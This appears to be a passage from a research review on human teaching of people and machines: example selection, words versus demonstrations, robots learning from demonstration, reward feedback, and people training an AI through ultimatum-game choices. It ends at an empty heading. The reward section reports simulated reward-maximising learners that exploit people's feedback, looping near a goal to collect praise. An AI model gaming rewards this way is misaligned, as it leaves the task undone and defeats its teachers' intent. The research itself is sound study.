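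Another 20 people taught a simulated version of the robot, first without guidance and then with a new category. Before the second lesson, Cakmak and Thomaz asked half of them to use as few examples as possible and gave the other half step-by-step instructions for the best strategy. The robot's classification score (1 is perfect) averaged 0.72 over the first five examples with the strategy and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.82 for an optimal lesson. But only three of the ten people with the strategy left the robot with a single rule, and only one did so in five examples. They usually made the near misses correctly but changed the same relevant feature again instead of moving on to the next.

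In a larger study, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), 160 people taught categories of cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features. An "angry face", for example, needed only slanted eyebrows and a downturned mouth. Half received step-by-step instructions. The others knew there was a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples, but had to work out their own strategy.

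| | No instructions (80 people) | Step-by-step instructions (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the learner with one possible rule | 17 | 41 |
| Gave an optimal lesson | 1 | 17 |
| Learner's accuracy after as many examples as an optimal lesson needs | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The instructions had a large effect, with a d of about 1.3. This learner classified a face only when all the remaining rules gave the same answer. Otherwise it responded "Not sure", which counted as wrong. Its accuracy was therefore only 0.39, lower than guessing would give, even though it never misclassified a face.

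Even with the instructions, almost half of the participants gave examples that left more than one possible rule. Fifty-seven of the 80 said they had no trouble following the steps, so at least 16 of them must have gone wrong without noticing. Those who reported trouble struggled with the near misses, for example with remembering which features they had already switched. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest keeping earlier examples on the screen, or having the person give two very different positive examples and letting the machine ask about the remaining features one at a time.

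Without instructions, people often changed irrelevant features one at a time. A computer that can compare all the features at once doesn't need that many examples. But for an angry face with 16 features, the optimal second example changes 14 of them, and a human learner might not notice the two that stayed the same.

In another experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz advised people to choose borderline cases when teaching a program to recognise polar bears from the colours in photographs. The advice improved the program's accuracy after five examples (p = 0.046), although people without it had almost caught up by the end of the lesson. Advised teachers chose more pictures of other animals in snow, which the program could easily confuse with polar bears. They also chose one picture of a panda more often. A panda seems close to a polar bear to a person who knows that both are bears, but the colours in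 this picture did not make it a borderline case for the program.

### Photographs for an image recogniser

Irrelevant features cause problems when people train machines with their own photographs. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 people use their phones to train an image recogniser to tell apart three similar household items, such as jars of spice. The participants took 30 photographs of each item and knew that the recogniser should work anywhere, at any time and for anyone.

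Seventy-seven people varied their photographs in some way. Most of them changed the distance or viewpoint, but only 39 changed the background and 19 the lighting. The other 23 varied none of these, and five of them said that consistency was important. If every picture of the curry jar has a black stove behind it, the recogniser may learn to associate curry with the stove. One participant suspected something like this after the recogniser seemed to confuse the curry with a jar of cumin that had a black lid.

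Almost everyone photographed the logo or label, which appeared in 85% of each person's pictures on average. Hong and colleagues compare this to starting with extreme examples, because the label is usually the clearest difference between two jars. Many participants seemed to assume that the machine would read the words, as a person would to tell the jars apart.

After testing the recogniser, people could train it again for a bonus, but most kept the same strategy. The only significant change was that fewer of them varied the background. Their own tests gave them little reason to do better. Thirty people tested the recogniser with photographs that didn't vary at all, and a recogniser trained on objects in one setting will seem reliable if it is tested only in that setting.

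### Misjudging what a learner might believe

Human learners can also consider possibilities that never occur to the teacher. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018; journal article 2023) tested this in *When teaching breaks down* with a machine that lit up when blocks B and E were both on top of it, regardless of blocks A, C and D. They explained the rule to 20 people, who each chose between 3 and 20 examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6 out of 7.

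Ten new people learned from each teacher's examples and then predicted what the machine would do with all 31 combinations of blocks. Half of the 200 learners made more than one mistake. When they explained how the machine worked, 42 learners named the wrong combination of blocks and 45 gave the wrong kind of rule, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to spell a word.

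How many examples a teacher needs depends on which rules the learner considers. If the learner considers only rules that require certain blocks to be present together, three examples are enough: B and E together work, B alone fails, and E alone fails. But these examples also fit the rule "B with either E or C", so a learner who considers such rules also needs to see B and C fail together. A learner who thinks spacing matters needs to see the same blocks at different distances, which the online task may not have let teachers show.

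Aboody and colleagues ran a model learner on the teachers' examples. When they gave it only 30 simple rules to choose from, with at most two blocks joined by "and" or "or", it found the right one from 15 of the 20 lessons. With 120 rules to choose from, including combinations such as "B with either E or C", it found the right one from only five lessons.

The researchers then showed the same lessons to another 200 people, who had first learned how two similar machines worked. One machine needed a particular block and the other needed three. Correct explanations rose from 52% to 75%. The number of people who gave the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7, but the number who named the wrong combination barely changed, from 42 to 39. Many of the lessons were therefore sufficient once learners knew what kind of rule to look for, but some learners still needed more or better examples. The earlier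 machines may also have helped by giving people practice.

### The teacher or the assumed learner

In most of these studies, the label "suboptimal" reflects the learner that researchers assumed more than the teacher. Cakmak and Thomaz say that their participants were suboptimal only for the particular learners in the experiments, and that the same examples may be optimal for another learner. This defense is too generous on its own, because almost any lesson is optimal for some imaginable learner. It becomes persuasive if real people learn more from human teachers' examples than from the examples a model ranks highest.

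In the necklace study by Ham and colleagues, 151 people each made necklaces to teach 18 sets of patterns, and their necklaces worked better than the model's. The model ranks a necklace higher when fewer other sets of patterns could have produced it. For the patterns 000, 11 and 001, for example, it ranks 0000000111, which could have come from 13 other sets, above 0001100011, which could have come from 46 others.

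People made even simpler necklaces than the model did, and they tended to lay out the patterns in reading order. For the patterns 00, 100 and 101, people were more likely to make 0010010100, which has the three patterns in order from the left, while the model was more likely to make 1000000101. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for reading from left to right, the model fitted people's choices better. That preference alone, or a preference for simplicity alone, explained less. The teachers apparently knew something about how people read necklaces that the original model left out.

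In *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), adults picked one to three examples to teach an everyday category to a learner. Their choices were best matched by a model that selected examples for how well they represented the category as a group, either with or without an added preference for variety. Models that selected only for typicality or only for variety did worse, so these choices don't fit a simple rule about boundaries or clear cases either. For "mammal", a representative pair might be an otter and an elephant, rather than a dog and a cat, which are both typical, or a bat and a whale, which are varied but unusual.

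Some of the failures were the teachers' fault. The people who lost track of which facial features they had switched had the right strategy but carried it out badly. The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' study knew that their learners were beginners, yet were confident in lessons that left half the learners confused. Even if their examples were optimal for a learner with fewer ideas, part of the teachers' job was to anticipate what a beginner might think.

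In newer theories, what counts as a good lesson depends on the learner's limitations. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops the assumption that learners always work out correctly which concepts the examples rule out. It looks for a small set of examples that gives an error-prone learner a good chance of getting close to the right concept, and tests this approach with language models as learners.

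Ham, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* that the best example can even be false. Schools teach that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, although this isn't true on a curved surface. In their simulation, which involved no people, a teacher whose pupils could change their beliefs only a little used this statement to teach every kind of geometry, including one that contradicts it. The result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that wrongly believing space is flat is a less serious mistake than wrongly believing it is curved.

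## Showing compared with telling

Most teachers in the category studies had to rely on examples. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows that only filled pink shapes count can say so. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people play a game in real time to test when words teach more than demonstrations.

### A game of coloured shapes

One player, the learner, moved around a screen with five objects in each corner. Every object was worth 1 point or −1. The objects were pink or blue, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, so there were eight kinds. The learner saw only what the objects looked like, while the teacher also saw their values. In each of ten rounds, the learner had 30 seconds to study the layout and 8 seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either sent chat messages, which the learner couldn't answer, or played the same layout while the learner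 watched. At the end, for each of the eight kinds, the learner said what it was worth or chose "Don't Know".

The 208 pairs (416 people) who finished the first experiment each used one form of teaching and had a rule at one of three levels of complexity. Sumers and colleagues measured complexity as the number of features, counting repeats, that a compact statement of the rule has to mention. The table gives the odds ratios that their regression coefficients imply. The last column puts these on a familiar scale by assuming that learners who saw demonstrations got 70% of the values right at each level.

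| Example of a rule | Complexity | Odds ratio for words over demonstrations | Accuracy with words, if 70% with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink shapes are good | 1 | 1.2 | 74% |
| Filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good | 4 | 2.3 | 84% |
| Hollow triangles and filled blue shapes are good | 6 | 3.6 | 89% |

Accuracy fell as the rules became harder, and it fell faster with demonstrations than with words. Between the simplest and hardest rules, the odds of a correct answer dropped by about 59% with words and 86% with demonstrations. These figures are approximate because the regression gives every extra point of complexity the same effect. The hardest rule's complexity score is also questionable. It is 6 in the published ranking that Sumers and colleagues used, but the rule as worded in the table mentions only four features, as many as the middle rule.

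Learners who saw demonstrations also tended to infer rules simpler than the true one, by about half a point more on this scale than learners who read messages (p = 0.045).

### One rule, told and shown

For example, one teacher in the game described the middle rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Those seven words identify the four good kinds, and a learner who assumes the description is complete can infer that the other four are bad.

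If the teacher demonstrates instead, and the best corner holds two filled pink triangles and three hollow blue triangles, the teacher collects all five. The learner has then seen the teacher choose two of the eight kinds. Each of the other six could still be good or bad, so 64 complete sets of values fit the demonstration. The simplest rule that fits is that triangles are good. It is right about both kinds the teacher collected and two kinds of square, but wrong about the other four kinds, so a learner who used it would score no better than by guessing. Any other rule based on a single feature would also get half of the values right.

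Later rounds can correct the mistake. If the teacher collects a hollow blue square, squares can't all be bad, and if the teacher skips a hollow pink triangle within easy reach, triangles can't all be good. But the learner has to notice these clues and remember them from one layout to the next. Sumers and colleagues say that language can transmit the rule itself, while a demonstration gives examples from which the learner has to infer it.

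Oversimplifying matters less with the hardest rule, because "triangles are good" gives the right value for six of the eight kinds. Some teachers may therefore have deliberately taught a rough rule to earn the learner points quickly, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the lost accuracy may reflect that choice.

### Hiding the features from the teacher

If telling works better than showing because words can name features, it should lose that advantage when the teacher can't see any features. The second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, tested this. Half of the teachers saw the objects' shapes, colours and fills, as before, and the rest saw only each object's position and value. Each pair worked with one of the two easier rules from the first experiment.

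Teachers who couldn't see the features wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Such messages can be accurate but give no information about the next layout, where the objects have moved. With the middle rule, these teachers' learners knew much less by the end than learners whose teachers could name the features. Even with the simplest rule, they scored fewer points over the game than learners who saw demonstrations. One teacher spelled out the value of every object in every round.

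Hiding the features from teachers had little effect on demonstrations. If Sumers and colleagues coded their variables as in the first experiment, the odds ratio for words over demonstrations was about four times as high when teachers could see the features as when they couldn't.

The result held when Sumers and colleagues removed pairs whose teachers had plainly misunderstood, and again in a follow-up with layouts that were easier to describe. This makes it less likely that the teachers with the reduced view were just confused or had trouble pointing out particular objects in words. A more basic limitation is that these teachers lacked the rule as well as the vocabulary, because they couldn't work out that pink was good without seeing any pink. The experiment therefore supports the idea that words need shared features to convey a rule, but it can't separate the effects of not knowing the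 rule from those of not being able to name it.

### Demonstrators who played to win

People who demonstrated without seeing the features didn't know the rule, yet they taught about as well as people who could see everything. This was possible because most demonstrators were just doing the task. In the second experiment, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75%) earned the highest possible score for the layout, and the rate didn't differ detectably between conditions.

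In Ho and colleagues' grid games, by contrast, demonstrators took detours over safe colours and looped back to repeat them. Demonstrators in the present experiment had only 8 seconds, and detours would have used up time they needed to collect points. They may also have thought that a perfect performance was the clearest lesson, as it would be for somebody who wanted to copy the route.

The game therefore compares telling with something close to doing, and may understate how much a carefully chosen set of examples can teach. *Teaching categories via examples and explanations*, a 2023 article by Moskvichev and colleagues, supports this. According to *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute summary, examples and words worked equally well when teachers could use as much of either as they liked, and learners did best when teachers used both. Words were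 more reliable only when teachers were limited to ten words or two examples.

### When teacher and learner see different things

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) used an earlier version of the game that gave teachers more freedom. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour indicated the size of the gain or loss. Teachers again either chatted or demonstrated, and saw either the learner's whole display or only the values. Two other groups played alone, one seeing the values and the other only the shapes and colours.

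| Group | Number of pairs or players | Average total score (highest possible 186) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, saw the values | 56 | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw only the values | 47 | 105 |
| Chat, teacher saw the whole display | 42 | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw the whole display | 36 | 98 |
| Chat, teacher saw only the values | 39 | 59 |
| Alone, saw only shapes and colours | 55 | 59 |

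When teachers could see only the values, learners who received their messages scored the same on average as people with no teacher. Learners who received demonstrations from teachers with the same limited view scored much higher than those who received messages (d about 1.2, 95% interval roughly 0.8 to 1.7).

Sumers and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each learner valued particular shapes, colours and combinations from what the learner collected in the last three rounds, because points alone don't show exactly what a learner believes. Only learners whose teachers could chat about the shapes and colours valued the best combination, such as pink circles, as highly as they should have. Those who watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general.

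A demonstration leaves this kind of detail unclear. If a teacher collects three circles for 18 points, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2. The teacher could have shown the value of a pink circle by collecting only that one, since learners could see the demonstrator's score and it didn't affect anyone's pay. Sumers and colleagues found no clear sign that teachers did this, as the demonstrators' scores didn't differ detectably from those of people who played alone with the values in view.

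Teaching with words also had a weakness. Many teachers named the most valuable objects straight away but said that triangles were worthless only much later, or never, so their learners knew one part of the rule precisely but were missing the rest.

Both studies found that words fail when the teacher can't see what the learner sees, while demonstrations still work. When both see the same things, words and demonstrations worked equally well in the 2020 study, but words worked better in the 2023 study. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In 2020, a learner could score well by following one simple rule, "collect circles". In the 2023 game, words and demonstrations were also nearly equal when one feature was enough, and words did better only when the learner had to combine features. The 2023 study also tested knowledge of every kind of object, so learners couldn't make up for a missing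 detail with a generally good strategy.

### Passing on a rule in conversation

The learner couldn't reply in either game. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, let people talk freely. In each of about 100 pairs, a teacher clicked through 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species, then explained the species to a student in a chatroom. Both then sorted 50 new creatures. Across 50 species, students were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2), although the students had never seen a labelled example.

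The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, students disagreed with their own teacher about 11.1 of the 50 new creatures. When Chopra and colleagues paired students with a different teacher of the same species, the number rose to 13.5. Some students did badly because their teacher had not found the obvious word. One teacher described bugs without wings as "like a worm", which leaves out the feature that matters.

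Learning from conversation took about 57 seconds less than learning from the pictures. This is weaker evidence for the efficiency of language than it seems, because teachers had to click on all 50 pictures whether or not they needed them, while the conversation time counted only the typing of relevant messages. The pictures were also chosen at random, apart from a few guaranteed members of the species, and a helpful teacher could have picked far fewer.

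### The price of a general statement

Teachers in the chatroom mostly used generics and sentences with words such as "all" and "some", rather than describing individual creatures or telling students which ones to click. A generic is a statement about a whole kind, such as "they have saber teeth". In *How many observations is one generic worth?* (2020), Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum measured how much people conclude from a single generic.

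One theory implies that telling someone "feps have white wings" should change their mind as much as showing them one example. On this theory, the statement is true if the share of feps with white wings exceeds some threshold, but the listener doesn't know the threshold. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a share of 70% has a 70% chance of exceeding it. A randomly chosen fep would also have a 70% chance of having white wings. The same reasoning applies to every other share, so the statement and the example are equally good evidence. After either one, a listener who started out thinking every share was equally likely would expect the next fep to have white wings with a probability of 2/3. After two examples, the probability would be 3/4.

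Tessler and colleagues tested this with a story about a scientist on a newly discovered planet. Participants either read a generic statement or saw the scientist present one to four examples, on purpose or by accident, then rated the chance that the next one would have the same property. A generic statement led to stronger conclusions than one deliberate example. In a second experiment, with 339 people in the analysis, the scientist also named the property while presenting each example ("White wings"). A generic statement had about the same effect as two deliberate examples or three accidental ones.

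Generics are therefore powerful partly because they direct the learner's attention to the relevant feature. Without the name, people needed more examples to reach the same conclusion, particularly for a bird's wings or a flower's centre, which are easier to overlook than a squeak. Sumers and colleagues' learners had the same problem on a larger scale, because seeing someone collect a triangle doesn't show which of its features mattered.

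Tessler and colleagues also write that a generic with an example was stronger than a generic alone. But their statistical comparison favours no difference between the two by 98 to 1, so the claim needs another test. They expect the number of examples that match a generic, two in this case, to depend on how varied the category is, since someone learning that mammals are warm-blooded needs to see a bat and a whale as well as a bear. The ratings measure how far people generalised, and there is no right answer to check them against.

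### Skills that are hard to put into words

The concept games favour language because everything that matters in them has a common name and the learner has to apply a rule to new objects. Neither is quite true of tying a shoe. Few people have words for how tightly to pinch a loop or which way to turn the wrist, so a teacher limited to speech is in much the same position as the teachers who couldn't see the shapes. The child also needs to learn the sequence itself, so one example shows most of what there is to learn.

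Demonstrations work better than spoken instructions when people have to remember and carry out a series of actions. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews experiments in which both children and adults recalled action sequences substantially better after a silent video than after spoken instructions. *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions* attributes this to the extra memory of sights and movements that people form when they watch somebody act. These experiments test memory over a short period, and participants don't have to work out a general rule.

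When the lesson is the meaning of a word, telling can again have the advantage over showing. *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs* found that children learned new verbs better from verbal than from visual presentation, regardless of age, and that repeating the material did not eliminate the difference.

Talking does help with teaching some physical skills, however. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* cites a study by Morgan and colleagues of people learning to make stone tools by striking flakes off a rock. Those whose teacher could talk made better tools than those who only imitated or whose teacher could only gesture, and the benefit lasted as skills passed along a chain of learners. Sumers and colleagues mention a similar study whose researchers suggested that words helped by conveying particular concepts, such as the surface to strike. If so, words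 help because learning to make stone tools involves learning a rule as well as a movement.

### What teachers choose

Sumers and colleagues assigned each teacher to use either words or demonstrations, so we can't tell from their games which method teachers would have chosen. Older research they cite found that young children tend to teach by demonstrating, while older children and adults tend to use language. In the second experiment, demonstrators rated the game with the middle rule as easy, while their learners rated it as hard. This suggests that young children may demonstrate partly because it is easier for the teacher, even if it is harder for the learner.

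Adults still demonstrate even when they can explain. Sumers and colleagues note that demonstration is common in music, dance, cooking, sport, martial arts, medicine and vocational training, even though these fields have large technical vocabularies. Teachers in these fields often talk while they demonstrate, and their words can convey some of what the examples would otherwise have to show. In the study of graspable objects, for instance, the three people who showed the robot no counterexamples were all free to explain themselves.

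These observations are weak evidence of how people choose between showing and telling when they are free to do either, because they come from different people teaching different things. A music teacher may sing a phrase because singing is quick, because words can't convey the phrase, or because music teachers customarily do so. A direct test would have the same people teach both a rule and a movement, charge them the same amount for a minute of talking as for a minute of demonstrating, and record how they divide their time.

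### Instructions and examples for machines

Some of the same trade-offs appear in artificial learners. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated teachers and learners developed their own ways of communicating. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, while language worked better on hard ones and was less affected by incompetent teachers. Unlike these programs, people start the game with a shared language, which may be why words were no worse than demonstrations even for the simplest rules.

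Large language models can also learn a task from either a description or examples. A user can write "map a country to its capital city" or supply a few countries with their capitals and let the model continue the pattern. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) reports that a description alone sometimes works nearly as well as examples, and that combining the two often works better still.

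Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for an explanation in models' attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. For instructions and for examples, they picked the 20 heads that did most to make a model perform the task. The two sets shared only seven heads in two versions of a small Llama model, and four in two versions of a larger one.

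They then combined the activity of the chosen heads into a single pattern and added it to a model that had received neither instructions nor examples. In the best models, the pattern derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Adding both the instruction pattern and the example pattern usually worked better than adding one. But in some models, adding the same pattern twice helped about as much, so the gain can't come entirely from combining different information. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may work differently.

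The choice of examples matters for language models as well as people. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared sets of two, four or eight examples that fitted several rules with sets of the same size that pointed more clearly to one rule. Models were more accurate with the clearer sets on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. Sumers and colleagues' learners would presumably also have gained little from more demonstrations of the "triangles" kind.

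The vocabulary problem arises for robots when an object has no familiar name. RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell* says that a person can take minutes or hours to find a text description that lets a robot recognise an unusual part, and proposes showing the robot the object instead. Murray, Gupta and Cakmak's *Teaching Robots with Show and Tell* (2025) describes a system that combines a spoken or written explanation with a visual demonstration to produce a robot program, including steps that repeat and steps that depend on a condition. A single demonstration of a task with conditions shows only the steps the person happened to take, but the explanation can state the condition they depend on.

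## How people teach robots and other machines

Most of the demonstrators in the showing experiments believed they were teaching a person. The graspability study was an exception, but its robot couldn't respond to the lessons. People might demonstrate more carefully for a machine because they think it has no common sense, or less carefully because they expect it to record everything exactly. They know roughly how a child or another adult will interpret a demonstration, but few of them know how a robot learns.

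### Demonstrating to a robot that copies

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid robot across a table. For four of the actions, the manner mattered, as in cleaning a window with a sponge, where the teacher has to show the wiping but the sponge can end up anywhere. For the other four, only the goal mattered, as in putting a telephone handset on its hook, which can be done by any route.

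First demonstrations lasted an average of 9.81 seconds when the manner mattered and 6.58 seconds when only the goal did. People also moved the object faster when the manner mattered, at 0.36 metres per second compared with 0.21. These large differences are weak evidence about teaching, because wiping a window takes longer than hanging up a phone even when nobody is watching. Vollmer and colleagues didn't record anyone doing the actions without demonstrating them, so we can't tell how much of the extra three seconds was for the robot's benefit. Still, the recordings show that a robot could use the length and speed of a demonstration as a clue to whether the manner matters.

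The study's stronger evidence comes from varying how the robot responded. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the object's whole path or moved it straight to the end point. The person could repeat the demonstration as many times as they liked, and the robot responded the same way each time. The robot never learned anything, although the researchers had said it would try to replicate the movements.

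The table shows how many times people demonstrated each action on average. Three of the four figures are calculated from the published averages.

| | Robot copied the whole path | Robot went straight to the end point |
|---|---|---|
| Manner mattered | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Only the goal mattered | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Vollmer and colleagues expected people to correct the robot for copying the whole path when only the goal mattered, because it would also copy irrelevant movements. Instead, people gave more demonstrations when the robot went straight to the end point, even for actions like hanging up the phone. The article is inconsistent about whether this difference was significant. People may have made few unnecessary movements, so that an exact copy looked right, or they may have thought there was a proper way to hang up a phone.

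### How the feedback loop works

A person teaching a robot has to guess from its behaviour what it has learned. If the robot seems to have missed something, the person demonstrates again, usually with changes. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Vollmer and colleagues found that people emphasised the important parts of an action after the robot got it partly right, and simplified the action after the robot got it wrong.

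A robot could use this to find out whether the manner of an action matters. If it copies everything, people stop after about one and a half demonstrations either way, so the robot learns very little from their reaction. If it takes a short cut, they keep demonstrating for longer when the manner matters. Vollmer and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should sometimes take the short cut on purpose to see whether the teacher objects. One extra demonstration would be weak evidence that the manner matters, however, because people also tended to repeat actions when it didn't.

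The robot's gaze influenced people while they were still demonstrating. For a third of the participants, the robot followed the object with its gaze and looked at the person's face just before its turn. For another third, its gaze jumped between the object, the start and end positions, and the person's face and hand, with timings based on recordings of one- to two-year-olds. For the rest, it stared at a fixed point.

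| Robot's gaze | Length of first demonstrations | Speed of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the object | 9.0 s | 0.24 m/s |
| Moved at random | 8.9 s | 0.28 m/s |
| Fixed | 6.7 s | 0.32 m/s |

People moved the object more slowly for the robot whose gaze followed it than for the robot that stared (d about 1.1, 95% interval roughly 0.4 to 1.8). But another group's robot looked around at random, regardless of what the person was showing, and neither the length nor the speed of demonstrations differed detectably between that group and the group whose robot followed the object. People may therefore slow down for any robot that seems to be looking around, without judging how much it has understood.

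Teachers can easily misjudge whether a robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compares how often robots in 20 studies updated what they had learned with how often they appeared to. Vollmer and colleagues' robot is an extreme case, because its gaze made it appear to be learning continuously when it wasn't learning. In this and other studies of robots that weren't learning, people still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing.

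When a robot learns only after the lesson, its teachers can't see what it still needs. Dallas and colleagues conclude that these teachers tend to give many similar demonstrations, and describe a 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues in which one robot changed its position between demonstrations and another stayed still. Both robots learned only after the demonstrations ended, but people teaching the robot that moved thought it more important to vary their demonstrations, and that robot performed better afterwards. Dallas and colleagues took their 20 studies from the reference list of a single overview and ran no experiment of their own. The studies also differ in their tasks and robots, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

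### Rewards that are meant as messages

People also teach by praising and scolding. Many machines use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually finds the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. A person can supply the reward, but this works only if people give rewards in the way the program needs.

Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path and into a house. Its owner gives it 1 point for every step forward, including the last one, and takes away half a point for every step back. Read as messages, the points clearly mean that forward is right and back is wrong.

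A learner that maximises reward will instead keep stepping back and forward outside the door and never go in. When it is one step from the door, it can go in for 1 point, which ends the game, or it can step back and then forward again. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, stepping back and forward once is worth −0.5 + 0.9, or 0.4 points, and repeating this for ever is worth about 2.1 points. The owner could fix the problem by taking away more than about 0.7 points for each step back, or by rewarding only arrival at the house.

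*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people create such loops. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs make one move each on a grid with a path, a garden and a house. After each move, the person gave feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six people gave feedback that contained at least one loop a dog could benefit from. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment only if the person's own answers implied that a dog would prefer the whole sequence to nothing.

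The type of reward made little difference. When the scale had only physical rewards and punishments, 36 of 40 people created a loop, and when it had only praise and scolding, 35 of 40 did. But people didn't all reward the same moves. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

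Ho and colleagues tested whether people would stop rewarding every step once the dog knew the way, using a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever the participants did. People reduced their rewards as it improved, but slowly. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven game days in a row, they were still rewarding the correct steps before the last one, although the average total reward for a six-step loop through the garden was no longer detectably above zero (0.19, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.55).

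In the last three experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. Each of 540 people trained one of six programs for 10 game days. Four maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, much as an observer in the grid games treats a step as evidence of the demonstrator's goal. Two of the experiments presented the learner as a dog, and the third presented it as a four-year-old boy.

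People generally taught both kinds of program to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching them to finish the task when the programs treated feedback as a message. The reward-maximising programs often went back and forth on the path collecting praise. They could be taught, since a simulated teacher that rewarded arrival and punished wrong moves succeeded with all six programs. But people didn't give the reward-maximising programs smaller rewards for steps along the path, even when they could see the programs exploiting those rewards.

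Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate, but people may instead mean their rewards as incentives and design them badly. Ho and colleagues mention that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. The last three experiments are some evidence against the bad-design explanation, since people kept rewarding the loops after seeing them. But they could fix a loop only if they worked out its cause, and a dog that keeps turning back near the door might just look confused.

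People on the receiving end also seem to treat punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if its meaning was clear. So a teacher who assumes that learners read feedback as a message may be right when the learners are people.

Nobody in the 2019 experiments thought they were training a robot or an AI. The results show what happens when a reward-maximising program receives the feedback people would give a dog or a child, but not whether people would give the same feedback to a learner they knew was a machine.

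### Turning down money to train an AI

Machines can also learn from choices people would make anyway. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested whether people choose differently when they know a machine is learning from them. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not Mark Ho, who led the grid-game studies.) The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

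In five experiments, people who knew their choices would train an AI to make offers changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), a conference paper by the same team, reports experiments in which people accepted or rejected 24 proposed splits of $10. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people, and the offers ranged from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, while a control group of 103 heard nothing about training. Those training the AI accepted fewer offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The test statistic corresponds to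 a d of about 0.36, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

These people might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group also accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (d about 0.7), and the difference was similar for people who would meet the AI themselves (d about 0.6). Treiman and colleagues point out that this needn't be pure altruism, because people may have hoped that others would train a fair AI for them in return.

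Participants gave up very little money to do this, because their bonus was only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The experiments show that people will give up a little money to teach an AI, but not that they would do so when more was at stake.

The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer. The control group saw neither. People might reject an insulting offer more readily when they feel watched, just as people in the mirror game moved differently in front of a partner who had nothing to learn. A control group that saw the webcam but knew that nothing was learning from them would separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of teaching.

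This experiment is still closer to a comparison of showing with doing than the robot and dog experiments are, because the control group was only playing the game. People may also have been teaching a different kind of thing. In the coloured-tile game, demonstrators took detours to show which tiles really were safe, but someone who rejects $3 to train an AI might accept it otherwise. The rejection would then mislead a machine designed to predict what people will accept, though it would be a good guide for one designed to learn what people think it should offer. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants which of these the AI would learn, or how.

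People in the 2024 study who had trained an AI also kept up their altered behaviour when they played again, knowing that no AI would learn from them this time. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or have come to see low offers as less acceptable after treating them that way for a whole session. Under any of these explanations, data that someone provides after a training session may not show how they would have behaved without it. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three later experiments by the team on whether people make such changes intuitively or after deliberation.

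### What people would do if they could choose

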